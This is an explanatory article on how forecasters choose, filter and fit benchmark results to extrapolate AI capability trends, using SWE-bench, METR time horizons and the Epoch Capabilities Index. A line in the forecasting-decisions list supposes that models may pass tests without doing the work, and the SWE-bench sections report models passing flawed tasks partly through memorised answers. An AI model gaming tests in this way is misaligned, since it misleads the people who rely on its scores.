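# Selecting and filtering benchmark results to extrapolate AI progress

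## How a table of scores becomes a trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, which researchers use to score AI systems. Developers and independent testers have run AI systems on some benchmarks for years, so a forecaster can plot the scores against time, fit a line or curve, and extend it to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) uses this method to forecast how well AI agents would fix software bugs at the start of 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates that, if its trend holds, sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031 AI systems will be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month.

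Such forecasts use few data points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks, with seven to ten points for each. With so few points, adding or removing one result can change the slope, and the forecaster has to choose which results to include before fitting a curve.

### What one row contains

Forecasters often take scores from a leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores that often come from different testers and setups. A complete row has a model, a scaffold, a score, a tester and a date. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs it over repeated steps. For example, a row for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would read "DeepSeek R1-0528, Agentless, 57.6%, DeepSeek, May 2025". Here Agentless is the scaffold, and DeepSeek tested its own model.

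The scaffold matters a great deal here. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, ran the same model with the tools that their research institute, Epoch AI, was using at the time, and it scored 33%. They give similar pairs for two other models, and Pimpale and colleagues give one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | Lower score on SWE-bench Verified | Higher score on SWE-bench Verified |
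|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 33% (simple scaffold) | 62.2% (best public scaffold) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (no custom scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |

A leaderboard that left out the scaffold column would show two contradictory scores for each of these models.

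Testers may count different things when they score the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI uses only 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, according to its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. GPT-5's published score covers 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489. These differences probably matter little, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would move GPT-5 Mini only from 59.9% to 59.8% on one public leaderboard. The number of attempts is a bigger concern, because some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one, while a pass@1 score counts a single attempt per task.

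A score may come from a different model than the one it represents. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time Kwa and colleagues wanted to test it, so they tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. They generally date models by the developer's first public announcement, whereas Pimpale and colleagues use the official public release. A model's score can also depend on when it was tested. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and retested key models, which scored significantly higher than before.

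Many scores are missing. Krakauer assembled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks and could fill 42% of the cells. He found SWE-bench Verified scores for 21% of the models. Testers also choose what to run. METR, the non-profit evaluation group where Kwa and colleagues did their work, warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026 that page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a measurement.

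### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes and other small changes from twelve popular open-source Python repositories. For each task, the model receives the repository as it stood before the fix and the text of the issue describing the problem. It has to find the relevant code and write a patch. The tester then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests failed because of the bug and should now pass, and the Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks for which both sets pass.

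SWE-bench Verified is called "Verified" because 93 software developers reviewed tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people on each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were still faulty, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Most of the tasks are small. The reviewers judged that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A score of 80% therefore means that a system can make most small, well-described repairs in familiar Python code, which is useful but much narrower than software engineering as a whole.

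### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, and it cannot rise above 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this fixed ceiling by measuring ability in terms of task length. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR measures it in three steps. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has no good human times and relies on estimates.) It then runs the AI system on every task several times and records each run as a success or a failure. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the system's successes:

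p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit gives h and β for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a system succeeds on about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 36% of tasks twice as long.

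The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks, and METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

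The task set still limits measurement in practice, because METR can locate the 50% point only if the system fails some tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. That November, it published a further capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

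### Fitting a percentage score

For a percentage score, the usual choice is a logistic curve against date. Pimpale and colleagues write it as

y = σ(a·x + b)

where y is the score as a fraction, x is the date, and a and b come from the fit. The shape follows from a simple model of test-taking in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which the score is σ(α(C − D)), with C for the capability of the model, D for the difficulty of the benchmark and α for a slope that depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If capability rises by the same amount every month, the score follows a logistic curve in time. Pimpale and colleagues found some support for steady growth: among the best models, Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people comparing the answers of two models, rose almost linearly with release date.

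Two points are enough to fit a logistic curve. In the table above, the higher scores for GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) are 33.2% and 70.2%. The transformation ln(y / (1 − y)) turns a logistic curve into a straight line and these scores into −0.70 and 0.86. The rise is 1.56 in nine months, so the line's slope, a, is about 0.17 per month. A score of 90% corresponds to 2.20, which the line reaches almost eight months later, in October 2025. A straight line through the raw percentages would reach 90% in July and pass 100% soon after September, which is impossible. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower score of 62.3%, the logistic curve reaches 90% about five months later than it does with the higher score.

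This formula assumes that a perfect score is attainable. If some tasks are faulty, the real ceiling may be lower, and a forecaster can estimate the ceiling L by fitting y = L·σ(a·x + b). Krakauer did this and got 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But seven to ten data points per benchmark are too few to determine where a curve will flatten. On two of his five benchmarks, a straight line fitted better than any S-curve, and on a third, the best curve had a ceiling of 104%.

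### Fitting a time horizon

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so forecasters fit a straight line to their logarithm:

log2(h) = m·x + c

The horizon doubles each time log2(h) increases by 1, so the doubling time is 1/m. METR prefers this exponential trend because it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and because growth had shown no sign of slowing.

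A trend can be calculated from two rounded time horizons in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In minutes, their base-2 logarithms are 2 and 7.49, so the horizon doubled 5.49 times in 29 months, or once every 5.3 months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in early 2028.

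Points closer together give much less reliable estimates of the doubling time. Lee puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, which means two doublings in the six months after GPT-5, or one every three months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the doubling time would be about eight months, and at the upper end, about six weeks.

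Errors that change with time can distort a forecast far more than errors that affect every model equally. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days, reaching one-month tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all the horizons would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and new evaluation software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the trend line steeper.

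*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, in under two years, so some of the speed of that period may come from the scale of human time used to measure it.

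### Why forecasters use the upper edge

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Forecasters of AI capabilities usually want a trend in these models, and Pimpale and colleagues give two reasons. The best system determines which work people can automate at the time, and the most capable models are the most likely to bring new risks.

An average over all models can fall even when the best available system improves. Suppose the best score so far is 60%, and a developer then releases a large model that scores 70% and two cheap small ones that each score 40%. The average of the new releases is 50%, although the best score has risen by ten points. The average also shifts when testers run more small models.

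The forecaster fits the upper edge of the data. Pimpale and colleagues keep a result only if no earlier model scored higher, which is close to taking a running maximum. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a simpler forecast. In January 2026 she took the longest time horizon METR had measured, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and applied the long-run doubling time. That gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she concluded that she had been too cautious, though she noted how noisy the new estimate was.

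The upper edge rests on a handful of results, so a mistake about any one of them matters more than it would in an average. Before fitting, the forecaster has to make five decisions:

- which benchmark to use, since a trend can only cover the abilities that its tasks test;
- which models to count as the best of their time, including what to do about strong models that nobody tested;
- which date to give each result;
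- how to treat differences in elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through scaffold, prompts, tools and computing time;
- what to accept as a solved task when the tests are faulty or a model has found a way to pass them without doing the work.

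## Choosing a benchmark that can carry a trend

A benchmark is suitable for extrapolating a trend if it tests the ability the forecaster cares about and separates better models from worse ones throughout the period. Scores need room to rise, and each year's leading models need scores, preferably from one tester using one setup. The task set should stay the same, and the answers should stay out of the models' training data. Few benchmarks satisfy all these criteria, partly because meeting one can make another harder to meet.

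### Where the criteria conflict

Relevance matters most, since a precise trend in the wrong ability is of little use. Even a relevant benchmark is a proxy. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of benchmark also affects how advanced a model looks. *How good is Mythos?* puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model may have memorised some of the SWE-bench Pro answers.

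Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that scores get too close to the ceiling to separate models. The time depends partly on the slope α in the logistic formula σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, capability has to rise by 2·ln(4)/α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, so this takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML takes longer to saturate, but it is worse at separating similar models. Near the middle of the range, a five-point gain in capability adds about 10 percentage points to the score on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

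Hard new benchmarks leave plenty of room for scores to rise, but they lack results from earlier models. FrontierCode, for example, has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source software. On its difficult Diamond subset, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. All three models date from 2026, so their scores cannot show how fast models improved in 2024 and 2025. A tester could run older models if their developers still offered them, but many would probably score too close to zero to show much about how they differed.

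Having one tester use one setup removes many differences between scores, but no setup suits every model equally. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that lets a model do nothing except type commands into a terminal. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares some of the results with runs in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and with the scores that OpenAI had reported:

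| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads its smallest version by 13 points with the Terminus-2 agent harness and by less than 3 with Codex. The choice of harness can distort a trend as well as a ranking. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raises GPT-5's score by about 25 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4, so the measured gain between the two models is roughly 21 points larger with Terminus-2.

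When a tester improves the setup, the old and new results no longer form a single series. After Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, it limited its default graph for the benchmark to results from the new version. That graph omits older models that Epoch AI did not retest.

Keeping tasks stable similarly conflicts with keeping them out of training data. The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them. But the new problems may be harder or easier than the old ones, which changes scores for reasons unrelated to the models. SWE-bench Verified shows how large such a change can be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the 500 tasks OpenAI selected from it in August 2024. A forecaster who joined the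 two series would have seen the score double with no change in the model or scaffold.

### METR's nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR tested whether the rapid growth of time horizons on its own software and research tasks also appeared in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks. Each needed some way to estimate how long its tasks take people, and public scores for many frontier AI agents.

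METR's usual method needs a record of success or failure on every task, but most leaderboards publish only an overall percentage. One percentage cannot determine both the horizon h and the slope β. Where it had nothing else, METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks. It then searched for the value of h that made the predicted average score equal to the actual one:

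score = average over tasks of σ(0.6 · (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the human time for each task. (For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.)

For example, suppose that the 196 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers estimated at under 15 minutes take 7.5 minutes each, the 259 estimated at up to an hour take 30 minutes, the 42 estimated at up to four hours take two hours, and the last three take eight hours. A score of 50% then corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes, and a score of 80% to about two hours.

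When METR had results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, it also estimated the slope β. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6. Tasks would have to become about 47 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 50%, compared with about five times longer at a slope of 0.6.

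This rule excluded the video benchmark Video-MME, for which METR had used the length of the video as the human time. A longer video does not necessarily require more work, since a person can skip to the relevant part. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would put the model's 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes. METR recommends reporting the plain percentage for benchmarks like this.

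The remaining benchmarks gave widely different horizons and rates of growth:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

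Computer use was about two years behind the first group but improving at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Still, differences in doubling time greatly affect a forecast. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every three months grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months slightly more than doubles.

The individual estimates are rough. One METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, estimated human times for the mathematics benchmark MATH by attempting 28 questions himself, and he based those for LiveCodeBench on his memory of practising for job interviews. METR also checked its assumed slope of 0.6 on data for which it could estimate the real one. On METR's own tasks, horizons calculated from overall scores were usually within 25% of the originals. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much steeper, so assuming 0.6 made the horizons for high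 scores too long and exaggerated growth. The assumption also exaggerated growth on GPQA's science questions, where the slope for the best models was lower than 0.6. The broad agreement among the software, mathematics and science benchmarks is therefore better evidence than any one of their doubling times.

METR warns that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, in which case a survey of existing benchmarks mostly finds areas of fast progress. Requiring many public scores could strengthen this bias, because developers have little reason to keep reporting results on a benchmark that every model fails. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and grade, which makes them easier to train on than most real work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks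 hardly test. The results are good evidence that METR's own tasks are not an outlier among intellectual benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about work in general.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year after its release, SWE-bench Verified met most of the criteria. The top score rose from 33% to about 75%, and nearly every major developer reported a result. The top score then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Models may have been improving more slowly, or few of the remaining tasks may have been solvable.

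In 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve. They examined 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. Extending that rate to the other difficult tasks, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

OpenAI carried out a larger audit and published the results in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

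- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, demanding details of the code that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things that the description did not ask for. In one case the original change had fixed three problems, and the description covered only one of them.
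- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, the presence of tasks or answers in training data. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and another model judged how much they revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one Django task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the task's description and repair.

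These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks the questioning worked on. Recalling a repair under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that a model used it during a normal test. There is more direct evidence from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned both a parameter missing from the task description and the Django version that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

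### Explaining scores above 84%

OpenAI's percentages imply a ceiling, if the flawed tasks are truly impossible. Of the 138 audited tasks, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved everything else would pass 418 tasks and score 83.6%. By June 2026, several models had scored well above that. The table uses the scores in Anthropic's system card and assumes that each model passed every sound task, which gives the smallest possible number of flawed tasks it passed:

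| Model | Score | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 |

OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, but that can explain only part of the excess. If Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% is right, the ceiling is between 90% and 95%, and Mythos 5 is still slightly above it. Testers have also used different subsets of the tasks, but Anthropic's recent scores cover all 500.

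Better models may also pass flawed tasks honestly. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model that reads the surrounding code carefully might fix all three problems when the description mentions only one. But by OpenAI's figures, only 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, and seven had miscellaneous faults. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 33, it must still have passed about 27 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests. In some of those 49, a good programmer may be able to guess the required names and details from conventions in the code, but it would be surprising if that were true of more than half.

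Memorization is therefore probably part of the explanation. According to the third-party notes *SWE-bench*, Anthropic tried to measure its effect for Mythos Preview. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, giving weight to copied code and distinctive comments and discounting similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser filters. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over earlier models at every setting. This is good evidence that the gain over earlier models was not merely recall, but weaker evidence about the level of the score, because a model can remember what a test requires and write the code in its own way, which the filter could miss.

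OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. That seems too strong. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, scores rose by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 11 on SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on FrontierCode's Diamond subset. SWE-bench Verified still ranked these models in a plausible order, but the differences between its scores were no longer a reliable measure of how much the models had improved.

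That distance matters most when a forecaster converts scores into time horizons. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one reader estimated horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores and got 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The reader had not published the method because, without a known ceiling, the horizons "could really be anything". The simple task lengths used above show why:

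| Score | Horizon if 100% is attainable | Horizon if only 96% is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 94% | 11 hours | 41 hours |

If the benchmark's ceiling is uncertain by four percentage points, the answer changes little at a score of 80% but almost fourfold at 94%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use SWE-bench Verified for the period when the best scores were below about 80%, and should switch to another benchmark after that.

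### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the obvious replacement for SWE-bench Verified, did not last long. Scale AI, a data company, developed it with 731 public tasks in several programming languages that require larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

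OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 of them broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It had a commercial interest in the result, since Mythos 5 had scored 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 58.6%, but it published its method and both counts.

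The best score, 80.3%, is again higher than sound tasks alone would allow. It equals 587 tasks, while the two reviews leave only 531 or 482 sound ones, so a model with that score passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks. Part of the explanation is that some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (69 tasks) there. Lenient tests raise scores while strict tests lower them, so a forecaster cannot correct for "30% broken" by assuming a ceiling of 70%.

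SWE-bench Pro was meant to leave more room for scores to rise and to have less contamination. OpenAI found less contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But the benchmark used the same basic method, taking past changes from software projects and grading with the projects' own tests. Programmers write those tests to check one change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

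### Combining benchmarks into an index

Since individual benchmarks last only a few years, a forecaster may prefer to combine several. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by estimating a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. It uses the logistic formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope jointly.

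Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scored 50% on an old benchmark and model B scored 50% on a new one, and neither was tested on the other benchmark. Their scores alone can't show which is more capable. Suppose a third model scored 70% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The old benchmark's difficulty is then 8.5 points below the third model's capability, because ln(0.7/0.3)/0.1 is 8.5, and the new benchmark's difficulty is 13.9 points above it. Models A and B each scored 50%, so their capabilities equal the difficulties of their benchmarks, and model B is about 22 points more capable than model A. With only one shared model, a mistake in either of its scores would shift the whole comparison, so Epoch AI needs many overlapping results.

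The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports, and Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings for each model and benchmark. The ECI therefore covers a long period by dropping the rule that all scores must come from one tester using one setup.

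A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments, to receive an ECI value. Scores outside that range still enter the calculation, but they don't count towards the four. For example, Mythos 5's 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified would not count. The rule prevents Epoch AI from rating a model on a few saturated benchmarks, but it can delay a rating for a new model that few people have tested.

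One adjustment corrects for faulty tasks. Epoch AI put the error rate in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, at 43%. It therefore treats 57% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. This works if models cannot pass the faulty tasks. Applying the same correction to SWE-bench Verified, using OpenAI's figure of 16.4% for faulty tasks, would give Mythos 5 an impossible score of 114%.

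The main drawback of the ECI is that its values are harder to interpret. A score on SWE-bench Verified measures how many small repairs a system can make, and a time horizon refers to tasks of a certain length. An ECI of 160 has no such meaning, and Epoch AI itself calls a value on its own "an abstract number". Epoch AI does publish curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. But equal increases in the ECI need not correspond to equal increases in ability. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A linear trend in the ECI is therefore partly a result of how the index is calculated.

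A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the model to four separate abilities, partly because a single order of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions a more modest option, separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which are closer to what many forecasters want to predict.

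The choice of benchmarks still affects the ECI. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index covered nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. It now covers 59, including SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons, and each addition can change the estimates for older models. Because of this overlap, if the ECI and METR's time horizons both start rising faster, a forecaster should not count them as two independent signs of faster progress.

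## Which models count as the best of their time

Most models in a benchmark table have no chance of the top score, because developers release small, cheap versions alongside their large ones and many companies are far behind the leaders. When Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the ECI in September 2026, it used only 23 of the roughly 230 models from 2023 onwards in its table. The rule for picking those few determines what the trend describes.

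### Four selection rules

Forecasters have four main rules to choose from:

- All models: the forecaster fits every score in the table.
- Best model per developer: a score counts if it beats every earlier score from the same developer.
- Running maximum: a score counts if it beats every earlier score in the dataset, whoever developed the model.
- Plausibly-best filter: a score counts only if its model could credibly have been the best at that date, had testers run every relevant model.

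The ECI values of nine models from late 2025 show how much the rules differ:

| Model | Release in 2025 | ECI | Best yet from its developer | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 146.9 | yes | no |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.3 | yes | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October | 143.0 | no | no |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 146.1 | yes | no |
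| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 149.6 | no | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 150.0 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 | yes | yes |

Fitting a trend to all nine models would describe the typical release, but forecasters of the frontier rarely want that. Taking only the best model from each developer leaves seven results and prevents any one company from dominating the series. But it mixes leaders with followers, and followers may be catching up. Suppose the leader gains 10 points in a year while a rival gains 20, narrowing the gap between them from 20 points to 10. A line fitted to both companies' results would rise by 15 points, although the frontier rose by only 10.

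The usual choice is the running maximum, which keeps a model only if it scores higher than every earlier model. METR used this rule in its comparison of nine benchmarks, with time horizon as the score. The rule has the advantage that anyone who applies it to the same table will get the same series, but it can include or exclude a model because of a small difference in score. GPT-5 Pro sets a record by 0.3 points and GPT-5.1 falls 0.7 points short of one, and the 90% intervals for both scores are wider than either margin.

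The forecaster also has to decide which models to compare with each other. Epoch AI calculated one running maximum for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. GPT-4.5 therefore counts as a record in February 2025 with an ECI of 137.6, even though the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. A single running maximum starting with GPT-4 would have kept 18 models instead of 23.

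Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the choice of rule affected its main conclusion by preparing each dataset in four ways. One used the plain running maximum, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is close to the best-per-developer rule. The other two gave a value for every day, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. All four led to the same main conclusion, that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of capability.

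The straight lines between records correct for a bias caused by how often new models come out. Suppose the best models inside the companies improve steadily by 12 points a year. If a new leader comes out every six months, the best available model is on average three months old, and so 3 points behind. If one comes out every month, the average delay is half a month, or 0.5 points. The faster schedule therefore raises the daily record by an average of 2.5 points, even though research has not sped up.

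### When nobody tested the real leader

A running maximum finds the best model in the table, which may not be the best model in existence. In this invented example, testers never ran model B:

| Release | Model | Score | Tested | Record among all models | Record among tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 50% | yes | yes | yes |
| April | B | 70% (if tested) | no | yes | missing |
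| July | C | 58% | yes | no | yes (false record) |
| October | D | 75% | yes | yes | yes |

Model C was 12 points worse than the best model of its time, but the running maximum includes it. A forecaster working in July would see a rise of 8 points in six months, even though the frontier had risen by 20 points in three months. The plausibly-best filter removes C if there is good reason to think B would have beaten it. This leaves a gap in the series, but that does less harm than treating C's score as the frontier.

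If early leading models are missing from the series, it starts too low and the trend looks too steep. The trend looks too flat if recent ones are missing, because the series then ends too low.

METR ran into the first problem when it checked its results for AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. It compared the results of Epoch AI's tests on AIME-style questions with scores it had collected from various public sources. The time horizon rose faster in the collected scores, and METR thought this was probably because those scores didn't include models from early 2024.

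METR's data for LiveCodeBench began with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude 3 models. METR noted that Claude 3 Opus, the largest, would plausibly have done much better. The two models were released a week apart, and their ECI scores give some idea of the difference, with Haiku at 117.5 and Opus at 126.5. Epoch AI estimates that models of that kind were improving by 6 ECI points a year, so the LiveCodeBench series may start about a year and a half behind the frontier.

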